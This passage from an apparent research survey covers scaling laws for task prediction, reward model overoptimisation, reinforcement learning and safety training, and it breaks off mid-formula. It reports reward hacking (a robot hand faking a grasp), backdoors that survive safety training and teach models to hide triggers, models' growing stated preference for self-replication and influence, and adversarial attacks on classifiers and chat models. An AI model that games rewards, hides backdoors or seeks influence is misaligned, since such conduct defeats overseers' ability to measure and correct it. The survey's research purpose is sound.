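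The task loss isn't always the better intermediate step. Using the loss on ordinary web text instead cut the prediction error for the 7-billion-parameter model from 16.9% to 1.4% on ARC-Challenge, but raised it from 1.4% to 4.5% on HellaSwag. A forecaster has to choose between the two losses before seeing the result. Bhagia and colleagues found that forecasts tended to be worse for tasks whose loss varied more between the last ten checkpoints of a small model (the correlation was 0.82). A developer can measure this variation in advance and use it as a warning sign.

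The researchers also made the problem easier by leaving two noisy tasks out of the main set and by scoring each question by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer. The other common format lists the options in the prompt and asks for a letter. Models show no ability in that format until they have several billion parameters, so the ladder's small models would have shown no trend to fit.

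### How a steady loss gives a sudden score

Suppose a task requires 20 correct tokens in a row. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.90 gets the whole answer right 12% of the time (0.90^20). With probability 0.99, it succeeds 82% of the time. If L is the loss per token, accuracy is roughly e^(−20L). The table uses invented numbers in which the loss halves each time compute grows tenfold.

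| Compute | Loss per token (nats) | Each token right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 61% |

The loss follows a perfect power law throughout. But on a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would most likely score zero and the next smallest about two, so someone who saw only those scores might well conclude that scale doesn't help.

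Researchers have argued about such jumps since Wei, Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* in 2022. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) recounts that emergence means models below a certain size score near chance or show no trend. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo responded that the suddenness comes from the metric. All-or-nothing scoring turns steady progress into a jump, and a smoother score can make the jump disappear. The 20-token calculation illustrates their argument. Gadre and colleagues point out that it is a special case of their own curve, with ε and k equal to 1 and γ equal to the length of the answer.

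In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues related task scores to pretraining loss instead of model size. According to a summary by Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), Du and Zeng's team found that accuracy can vary smoothly with loss over part of the range but stays at chance until the loss falls to some threshold.

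Schaeffer's argument explains why many jumps look sudden, but it doesn't make them easy to forecast. In the invented example, a forecaster who predicts a loss of 0.05 nats, give or take 0.01, has to allow for any accuracy from 30% to 45%. A smoother metric, such as the probability of each token, avoids this problem only by measuring something else, which is not much use to someone who needs to know whether a model can write a whole working program.

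On multiple-choice tests, the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a better model raises the right answer's probability from 10% to 20%, but also raises the most likely wrong answer's from 15% to 30%, since both are fluent English. The loss on the right answer falls a lot, but the score doesn't change. Some jumps in score also persist when the metric changes. Lourie and colleagues cite work by Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) in which some improvements remain "stubbornly emergent".

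### Forty-six tasks sorted by shape

To find out how common irregular scaling is, Lourie, Hu and Cho went back to the results that Gadre's team had published for 46 tasks. They looked at how the score on each task changed with pretraining loss. A task counted as regular if its scores fell close to a straight line after an exponential transformation of the loss, which is the shape of Gadre's curve. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, met that standard. The other 28 fell into five groups:

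- inverse: scores get worse as the loss improves, which also happens on some tasks with released models
- nonmonotonic: scores change direction along the way
- noisy: scores improve, but with a lot of scatter
- trendless: scores show no clear relation to loss
- breakthrough: scores stay flat and then climb along an S-shaped curve

The word "reliably" in Gadre's title and "unreliable" in Lourie's therefore describe the same models. Gadre and colleagues had averaged scores on only the 17 tasks where at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. This filter removed tasks that were too hard for small models, but it kept CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge whose curve was nonmonotonic.

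The 39% figure could differ for larger models. The largest model tested had 6.9 billion parameters and most had fewer than half a billion, so some of the tasks that showed no trend may have been too hard for them. Bhagia's S-shaped curve can describe breakthrough tasks, but the flat part of the curve can't be used to predict where scores will start to rise.

To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to measure all their losses on the same validation set, and Lourie and colleagues show that the choice of set can reverse the conclusion. They compared models trained on RedPajama with models trained on C4, a collection of filtered English web pages. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss when the validation set was C4, but the C4 models did better when it was code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, the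 two kinds of model followed the same curve with C4 as the validation set, but the C4 models appeared far ahead with code.

Neither the models nor their test scores had changed. A likely explanation is that RedPajama contains code and C4 contains very little. A model trained on C4 must be strong in general to reach the code loss that a weak RedPajama model reaches easily, so at equal code loss the C4 model is the stronger of the two.

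Lourie and colleagues also compared Gadre's results with those of a second project, DataDecide, on the ten tasks that both had used. They measured every loss on C4. Three tasks changed their behaviour clearly:

| Task | Gadre's models | DataDecide's models |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | nonmonotonic | clean scaling law |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | visible trend | no trend |
| MMLU | improves | improves, with a different shape and amount of noise |

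Some of what looks like irregular scaling comes from how the models were tested. The BoolQ results differed because DataDecide's models covered too narrow a range of losses for the trend to show. For CommonsenseQA, the two projects used different architectures, prompts and numbers of answer options. Lourie and colleagues excluded another task, on social situations, because the software version that Gadre's team used for at least some of its runs had the wrong answers marked as correct.

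### Replies that change the measurement

In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) think that prompts and metrics cause most of the disagreement. They trained 255 models and tried several formats for MMLU. When the model picked a letter, scale explained only 28% of the variation in loss on MMLU, though the best accuracy was 82.0%. When the model continued the question with the text of an answer, without seeing the options, scale explained 68% of the variation, but the best accuracy fell to 57.7%. They settled on a compromise that lists the options and then scores the letter together with the full answer. With this format, scale explained 61% of the variation and the best accuracy was 81.3%.

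With suitable formats, the two-step method also worked across model families. Held and colleagues fitted the curve from loss to accuracy on their own models and checked it on released ones, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3. This is good evidence that MMLU is more predictable than it looked. They report similar results for various other tasks, but they didn't repeat the analysis of the 46 tasks, so it is unknown how many of the 28 irregular ones would become predictable with a better prompt.

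Another reply is to predict losses and leave accuracy out. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 528 models on six datasets, ranging from pure English to pure code, and related the loss on one dataset to the loss on another:

L₁ = K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

E₀ and E₁ are the loss floors of the two datasets, and K and κ are fitted constants. When the two losses came from separate models of the same size, each trained on its own dataset with the same number of tokens, κ was always between 0.88 and 1.13. The curves extrapolated well to models with 3.3 billion parameters, trained with 20 times the largest compute in the fit. Moving a scaling law to a new dataset this way takes little compute, since training eight models on the new data can be enough.

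The same kind of formula relates one model's training loss to its loss on the correct answers of a test. These task losses fell smoothly, without the jumps seen in accuracy, and on many tasks the gains grew as pretraining loss improved. When models trained on English were tested on code, the gains shrank as the models got better at English. A law for task loss is useful for studying transfer, but it does not predict how many answers a model gets right.

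Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs on the Line* that pretraining data had the most effect on these loss-to-loss relationships. Model size, training settings, the tokenizer and even a switch from the transformer to a different architecture generally had little effect. In their 2026 study of small models, Lourie and colleagues take this to mean that two models with equal loss have equal ability if they were pretrained on the same data. They checked this on several tasks with two versions of the transformer, and the accuracies of both versions fell on the same curve.

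This would explain why the choice of validation set can reverse a comparison, because those comparisons involve models trained on different data. It is also consistent with the 39% figure, because even if loss determines the score on each task, the curve relating them may not be simple or always rise.

Pretraining loss can also rank models incorrectly once they are fine-tuned. Springer's longer-trained checkpoints were better before fine-tuning but worse after it. This limitation is serious for alignment, because developers change both the data and the training objective when they make a model safer.

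### Replies that skip the loss

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fit accuracy to compute in one step:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The formula produces an S-shaped curve from only two constants. The invented 20-token example follows it exactly, because its −log Q is 20 times a loss that falls as a power law. OpenAI used a similar power law to forecast GPT-4's results on coding problems before training finished.

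The team fitted the law to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations, then used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ, which contains science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. A more flexible curve with a bend in it had an average error of 2.5 points. Each form was more accurate on six benchmarks, so these results give little reason to prefer one over the other.

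Krajewski and colleagues report that the direct law extrapolates better than the two-step method, in which the errors of both steps compound. Bhagia and colleagues found the reverse, and their direct predictions of accuracy from model size and data missed by more than 30 points on average. The two experiments also differ in several other ways. Bhagia's larger target used about 200 times the compute of the biggest model in the ladder. Krajewski's team extrapolated a much shorter distance, trained every model in this test on 20 tokens per parameter, and left out of the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. Excluding those runs is sensible, but it means the law can't predict an ability from models that don't yet show it.

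They also wrote down a law for coding problems that includes the number of attempts, k:

log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k

Q is now the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The last term lets the benefit of extra attempts depend on training compute, and in the fit, this benefit was larger for models trained with more compute. A scaling law for the number of attempts fitted to one model would therefore give the wrong slope for a larger model. On held-out data, predictions were off by 2.8 points on average.

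Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for a better predictor of task performance than compute or loss. They give the model an expert's solution and check, token by token, how closely the model's predictions follow it. One of their 80 measures is how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most probable. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the next step when given the earlier ones, so these measures can change while the test score is still at chance.

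They tested this on the training run of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps to forecast accuracy on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million. The forecasts were off by an average of 2.4 points with their measures, 5.9 with general loss and 5.5 with compute. Their method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, so its lower average error comes mainly from avoiding the largest errors.

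| Study | Forecast from | Target's compute relative to the largest in the fit | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagia and colleagues | size and data, through task loss | about 80 and 200 times | about 4 points |
| Krajewski and colleagues | compute | up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points |
| Patel and colleagues | agreement with expert solutions | about 18 times | 2.4 points |

The table can't be used to rank the methods, because the benchmarks and distances differ. Patel's law covers one model over training time, and the team says it is an open question whether the law holds across model sizes. The team also tested 18 reasoning models from six families. A combination of their measures ranked these models on unseen tasks with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. The models had different training data, so the weak result for loss fits Mayilvahanan's finding.

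### What better tuning could fix

Lourie and colleagues (2026) could not see their scaling law for loss with 4 hyperparameter settings per model size. With 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. It took this many because good settings are rare in small models. Of settings drawn at random, 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss in models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% in models with 134 million.

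With four random tries, the chance of at least one such setting is about 28% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger. A researcher who tries only a few settings for each will therefore tend to underrate the smaller model and find a slope that is too steep, or too much scatter to see a slope. At about four characters per token, 0.1 bits per character is nearly 0.3 nats per token, several times the predicted difference in loss between Chinchilla and Gopher.

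Thorough tuning is practical at this size, since one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million. Other details mattered less, and the choice of which parameters to count, which researchers have argued about for years, made little difference.

Poor tuning probably doesn't explain many of the 28 irregular tasks. The experiments measured loss, and Lourie, Hu and Cho had plotted scores against loss, not compute. If equal loss means equal ability, a badly tuned model has a higher loss and a correspondingly lower score, so it stays on the task's curve. More tuning would add points at lower losses, but it wouldn't straighten a curve that bends the wrong way.

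Tuning could matter more for forecasts that start from compute, because a badly tuned small model distorts both the first step of a two-step forecast and a direct fit like Krajewski's. Gadre's team searched 435 configurations to choose its small models but didn't tune again for other datasets or longer training, so some of its runs may well not have reached the lowest loss they could.

This argument depends on the equal-loss rule, which Lourie and colleagues assumed for most of their study. They checked the rule only on tasks that showed a signal in small models, which are the tasks most likely to show a trend. A direct test would be to tune small models thoroughly, run all 46 tasks on them, and count the curve shapes again.

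### Gaps between groups of questions

Even a regular law for a whole test can hide differences within it. Held and colleagues measure these with a relative scaling law, which compares the error on one group of questions with the error on a baseline group:

G(F) = γ × F^Δβ

G is the ratio of the two errors, F is compute, γ sets the size of the initial gap, and Δβ is the baseline's exponent minus the other group's. If Δβ is negative, the other group improves faster and catches up. If it is positive, a gap in the baseline's favour widens.

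On MMLU, the gaps between subjects mostly closed as compute grew. With one training dataset, the loss on humanities questions was 29% higher than on science and technology questions at 10^18 operations, but within 5% at 10^20. With another, the gap shrank only from 21% to 12%. The models' disadvantage on Canadian English relative to American English also shrank slightly with more compute, but their disadvantage on Nigerian and Sri Lankan English grew by 0.3% to 0.9% for each tenfold increase.

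Changes that small could come from the formula itself, which has no loss floor. Suppose two varieties have floors of 0.8 and 0.9, and a hundredfold increase in compute reduces the rest of the loss from 0.5 to 0.3 for both. The difference between their losses stays at 0.1, but the ratio rises from 1.077 to 1.091, or about 0.7 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, even though the models learn equally fast. Held and colleagues do have evidence for a real cause, though. Across ten varieties, relative improvement tended to be faster for those with more English speakers online (a correlation of at least 0.82), as one would expect if the amount of training text matters.

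They applied the same idea to 154 sets of questions about risky behaviour that Anthropic had generated with a language model. As compute grew, the models gave more probability to answers in favour of self-improvement, self-replication and gaining influence. The probability of answers that favoured scheming or resisting correction stayed flat or fell slightly, by at most 0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute.

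The split supports Canale's decision to fit a separate law for each risk, since one combined score would have averaged a rise with a decline. However, the evidence is thin, because the largest models used only about 1/4,000 of the compute of Bhagia's 13-billion-parameter target, and the probability of agreeing with a written statement is a weak predictor of what a model would do. None of the models had gone through safety training, so the slopes describe models before alignment methods are applied and don't show how well those methods work.

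## Optimisation experiments: how far training on a reward keeps helping

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune the model on good answers written by people. They then show people pairs of the model's answers, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred answer higher. Finally, the fine-tuned model (now called the policy) generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

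The reward model is only a proxy for what people want. Its errors do little harm at first, because answers with higher scores also tend to be better. But the further training optimises the score, the more it produces answers that the reward model scores too highly. Past some point, the proxy reward keeps rising while real quality falls. This is called overoptimisation, and developers would like to predict where it begins.

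### A model in place of the judges

Finding that point with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with an existing 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth, or gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. This let them optimise against a proxy and measure the gold reward at every stage.

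The team used two optimisation methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. For both, the team measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which compares how probable the final answers are under the new procedure and under the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms, so it grows very slowly, reaching 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000.

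One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the answer that scored highest on a small proxy was "A sponge". With 100 samples, it was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results on single questions are erratic, and with 30,000 samples the gold reward on this one was back up at 0.55, but averages over many questions followed smooth curves.

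### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the gold reward of the starting model to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward R followed one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − βd)  (best-of-n)

R(d) = d(α − β log d)  (reinforcement learning)

Here α and β are fitted coefficients, not exponents. Roughly, α is how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gains.

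The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/2β, and putting that value back into the formula gives a peak height of α²/4β. Halving β therefore doubles both the distance to the peak and the reward there. But the KL divergence is the square of d, and the number of samples grows exponentially with the KL divergence, so the higher peak can be very expensive to reach:

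| Invented coefficients | d at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | KL divergence | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 4 nats | about 150 |
| α = 1, β = 0.125 | 4 | 2 | 16 nats | about 24 million |

With reinforcement learning, the peak is at distance d = e^(α/β − 1), and its height is β times that distance. Small errors in β matter more here because β is in the exponent. If α is four times β, underestimating β by 5% makes the predicted distance to the peak about 23% too large, and a developer who relied on the prediction would train well past the real peak.

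The team chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the formula predicted the gold reward well. This was a smaller extrapolation than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, because d only rose from 2.4 to 3.2. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. The team chose it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse, and it can't be right near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

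They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which is a drawback because it is the only reward a developer can measure during ordinary RLHF training.

### Larger reward models, larger policies

The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For best-of-n sampling, both followed roughly logarithmic trends. For reinforcement learning, the team could keep α fixed and let only β fall as the reward model grew. A larger reward model therefore allows more optimisation before the gold reward starts to fall, and the fitted trends predict the height of the peak for each size. A logarithmic decline can't continue indefinitely, because a coefficient that falls by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in size eventually reaches zero, and the formula then has no peak.

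Gao and colleagues suggest different causes for the two coefficients. If the proxy reward were only the gold reward plus random noise, part of the optimisation would go into selecting answers that scored well by chance. In the simplest case, the gold reward would rise by a fixed fraction of the rise in the proxy reward and would never fall. They associate this gap between the two rewards with α. They attribute most of the later fall in the gold reward, and so most of β, to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned that longer answers are better keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

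In these experiments only the reward model grew. A developer planning a larger assistant also needs to know what happens as the policy grows.

The evidence on policy size is thin, because the team compared only two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results. This is mildly reassuring, since one might expect a more capable policy to exploit the reward model's flaws sooner. But two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, and the team says a closer look might reveal one.

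As a safeguard, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point, but this didn't help much in this setup. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, so the effect was like stopping training early. The team warns that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same gain, so a safe limit found with one method doesn't apply to the other.

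### Methods without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods train the policy on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. These methods have no separate score to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall.

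"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" reports experiments on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The training methods were DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty strengths. The gold reward was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. Many runs with a weak penalty did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

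Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence. A parabola in d, which is essentially the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as Gao's formula. So the hump also appears in a new family of methods, but its exact formula is still unknown. The measurements are also too coarse to determine it, because the team judged each model on 256 posts, which gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

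Model size mattered much more than it had for Gao's policies. At the same penalty strengths, the smallest model moved much further from its starting point and began to overoptimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimise, and with IPO it did so little or not at all. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as the length of a summary.

The two results may not conflict. In DPO, the policy also acts as a reward model, because the change in an answer's probability during training serves as its score. Enlarging the policy therefore enlarges the reward model too, and larger reward models delayed overoptimisation in Gao's experiments. Rafailov and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and three sizes from one model family are too few to establish a scaling law.

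They also found that training statistics are poor predictors of a model's quality. Among models of the same size, the built-in score's accuracy at ranking pairs of answers had no visible relation to the win rate. Pretraining loss is at least a rough guide to general ability, but preference training seems to have no equally useful measure.

### What more comparisons buy

A developer can also improve a reward model by collecting more human comparisons. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data and found that more data helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. They found no clean law for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

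Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the best reward that M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K can support:

R ∝ √min(log M, K)

The idea comes from a selection problem. If the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of m random answers is better than the average by about σ√(2 log m) when m is large. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about the rest, so no method can use them to do better than picking the best of those 2M. A KL divergence limit of K nats allows roughly as much selection as picking the best of e^K answers, so the smaller of 2M and e^K determines the reward.

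The full version adds a third quantity, p, the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. It represents how much comparisons made for one prompt help with another, and log(pM) replaces log M in the upper limit.

Suppose K is large enough not to matter and prompts overlap fully, so that p = 1. Squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10^4 to 10^8, doubles log M and so multiplies the attainable reward by √2, an increase of about 41%. If p is 0.01, going from 10^4 to 10^8 comparisons raises the reward by 73%, but from a lower starting point.

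The 41% is less reliable than it looks, for two reasons. First, the proof puts the attainable reward between an upper and a lower limit that differ by a factor of about √2, and the calculation assumes that the reward keeps the same position between them as the data grow. Second, a KL budget has to be at least 18 nats not to bind at 10^8 comparisons, and best-of-n sampling would need around 270 million samples per prompt to reach that.

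The team tested how reward depends on data in a larger version of Gao's setup. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of answers to up to 1,000 prompts. They then recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached at any n, using 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. They also tried a second method, which reweights the answers by their proxy reward, and added noise that flipped about a third of the labels.

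The square root of log M fitted the peak rewards closely in all ten combinations of proxy size, noise and method, with R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.947 and 0.992. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. Log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992 for the smallest proxy without noise, and it fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better than log M by a small but statistically significant margin.

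The choice between these two curves matters for extrapolation. Suppose both pass through the same rewards at 600 and 300,000 comparisons. At 10^8 comparisons, the square-root curve predicts a further gain equal to 72% of the gain over that range, and the logarithmic curve predicts 93%.

The fits also don't test the size of the effect the theory predicts. Each includes a free intercept, so it checks the shape of the curve but not whether squaring the amount of data adds 41%. The experiment's limit of 8,192 samples corresponds to a K of 8.0 nats. Under the law with p = 1, reward should therefore stop growing at about 3,000 comparisons, where log M reaches 8, but it kept growing up to 300,000. Either p was below about 0.01, in which case the fitted curve should have used log(pM), or the constants in front of log M and K differ enough to change where reward should stop growing. The experiment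 supports very slow returns to preference data more strongly than it supports this particular formula.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so reinforcement learning on these problems doesn't need a learned reward model. The training score is then much closer to the true aim, and the main question is how far extra compute keeps raising it.

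Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this and fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems solved, R:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises. The team's training recipe, ScaleRL, had a B of about 2. At that value, a model that has made 80% of its possible gain reaches 94% when the compute doubles and about 98% when it doubles again.

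To test the curve, they fitted it to the first part of a run and then continued training. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they used the first 50,000 GPU-hours to predict the score up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, they used the first 16,000 to predict up to 45,000. The later scores stayed close to the curve for both models. Three repeats of one recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, compared with a ceiling of 0.61 for ScaleRL.

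This is good evidence that a stable run can be extrapolated to two or three times its compute, but the law applies to one run at a time. Some of the recipes became unstable as compute grew, and the extrapolations held for the stable ones. The ceiling also depends on details unrelated to scale. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, but it made little difference in the finished recipe for the same 8-billion-parameter model. Methods that were ahead with little compute sometimes had lower ceilings.

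There is also no formula yet covering model size and pretraining compute, which Khatri and colleagues leave to future work. In their experiments, the mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling than the smaller model and overtook it with a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute.

They scored the models on 1,000 problems held out from the training collection. In runs with small batches, scores on other benchmarks stopped improving while the held-out score kept rising.

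Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested extrapolation on other kinds of task. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and some coding problems. They fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of each run and checked them up to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. One was Khatri's, and the other makes the score rise by a fixed amount each time compute doubles, a pattern Meta has reported for the training scores of its Muse Spark model. The second curve has no ceiling, so it must eventually fail for a score that can't exceed 100%.

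The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, so the early part of a run was not enough to show whether a ceiling was near. After that, the model trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely, while the one trained on both subjects levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average score, but much less so for coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues also derive both curves from a simplified model of training. These derivations are approximations that hold only over a limited range of compute.

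After training, the models usually solved more mathematics problems on the first attempt but fewer when allowed 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task on which the untrained model rarely succeeded, both results improved, from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. A law for first-attempt accuracy therefore doesn't predict the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts, which matters when even a rare success would be dangerous.

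### What a gold reward model leaves out

In Gao's and Aouad's experiments, the gold reward is right by definition, whereas human judgements can be wrong. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work and give the example of a robot hand trained on human feedback, which learned to look as if it was grasping a ball because the people judging it rewarded the appearance. In a synthetic experiment, a trick that earns an undeserved high score from the gold reward model counts as a real improvement. The measured curves therefore include the proxy's errors in predicting the labels, but not the labels' errors in representing what people want.

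More data wouldn't necessarily remove those errors. Aouad and colleagues added independent noise to each label, which averages out over many comparisons. But people make mistakes in the same direction. If most judges overrate long answers, a reward model trained on more of their comparisons learns that bias more accurately. The gold reward could then keep growing with log M while the quality of the answers stopped improving or fell.

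Models used as judges may also make the same errors as the models they judge. Gao's gold and proxy reward models had the same architecture, and the team notes that reward models tend to be substantially correlated. The gold model may therefore overrate some of the same answers as the proxy, which would make overoptimisation look milder than it is. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4, which is unrelated to the Pythia models they trained but, as a language model, may still share some of their errors.

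The policies in these experiments were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues think more capable systems may one day do so, and warn that their scaling laws may then break down. Laws fitted to weaker policies would not predict this breakdown, because the data would contain no deliberate manipulation.

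## Correction experiments: how much safety training larger models need

To stop a model from doing something, developers usually train it on examples of the right behaviour until tests show that the fault is rare enough. The laws for overoptimisation describe how far such training can go before it does harm, but not how much of it a larger model needs to reach a given standard of safety.

### Early results

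According to Canale, who reviews the earlier literature, Bai, Jones and colleagues found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that RLHF reduced the general ability of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, a loss known as the alignment tax. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters instead scored better after RLHF on tests given without worked examples.

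In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors in models and then put the models through safety training. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. According to Canale, the backdoors survived best in the largest models, and training on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour could teach a model to hide its trigger.

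These findings are compatible, because a large model can keep both its abilities and a hidden behaviour through safety training. But neither is a scaling law. A power law with a positive coefficient is positive at every size, so it can't describe an alignment tax (the ability a model loses in alignment training) that changes sign at around 10 billion parameters. The tax also depends on the training method, since mixing some pretraining updates into RLHF greatly reduced it for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model.

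Canale found no earlier paper that directly measured the effort needed to reach a fixed level of safety at different model sizes. The closest work was on adversarial attacks.

### Robustness from size alone

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ten Pythia models (14 million to 12 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 14 billion) to classify text, then attacked them. The six classification tasks included detecting spam, judging film reviews and checking whether two passwords match. Each attack added a short string, chosen at random or by an automated search, to the end of an input to make the model change its answer. The attack success rate is the share of inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

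The team chose classification because even the smallest model could do most of these tasks well. A model that can't do a task at all has no correct answers for an attack to turn into wrong ones, so a fair comparison across sizes needs tasks that every model can do.

Larger Pythia models were often, but not always, more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on two of four tasks.

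Only one test gave a steady trend, with larger models resisting attacks better. Howe and colleagues asked chat versions of Qwen2.5 harmful questions, then attacked each model on the questions it had refused. Unlike the classifiers, these models had already gone through safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones had learned more from it. That is plausible, but Qwen's training is less transparent than Pythia's, so the safety training may have differed between sizes. The smallest chat model also refused only about 56% of the questions before any attack, compared with 98% for the largest.

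The attacker's success rate varied much more regularly with the attacker's compute than with model size, where the relation was irregular. Against any given model, it rose smoothly as the attacker used more compute. This is a scaling law in the attacker's compute, like the curves for optimisation against a reward.

### Attack compute and defence compute

The team then used adversarial training to make the models harder to attack. In this method, the defender attacks the model, adds the attacked inputs to the training data with the correct answers, and trains again. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but each example takes more compute on a larger model, and the larger models needed more compute overall. They were often better at resisting kinds of attack they hadn't trained on.

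To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate on the spam task against the compute spent on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, a straight line means

A = k × D^s

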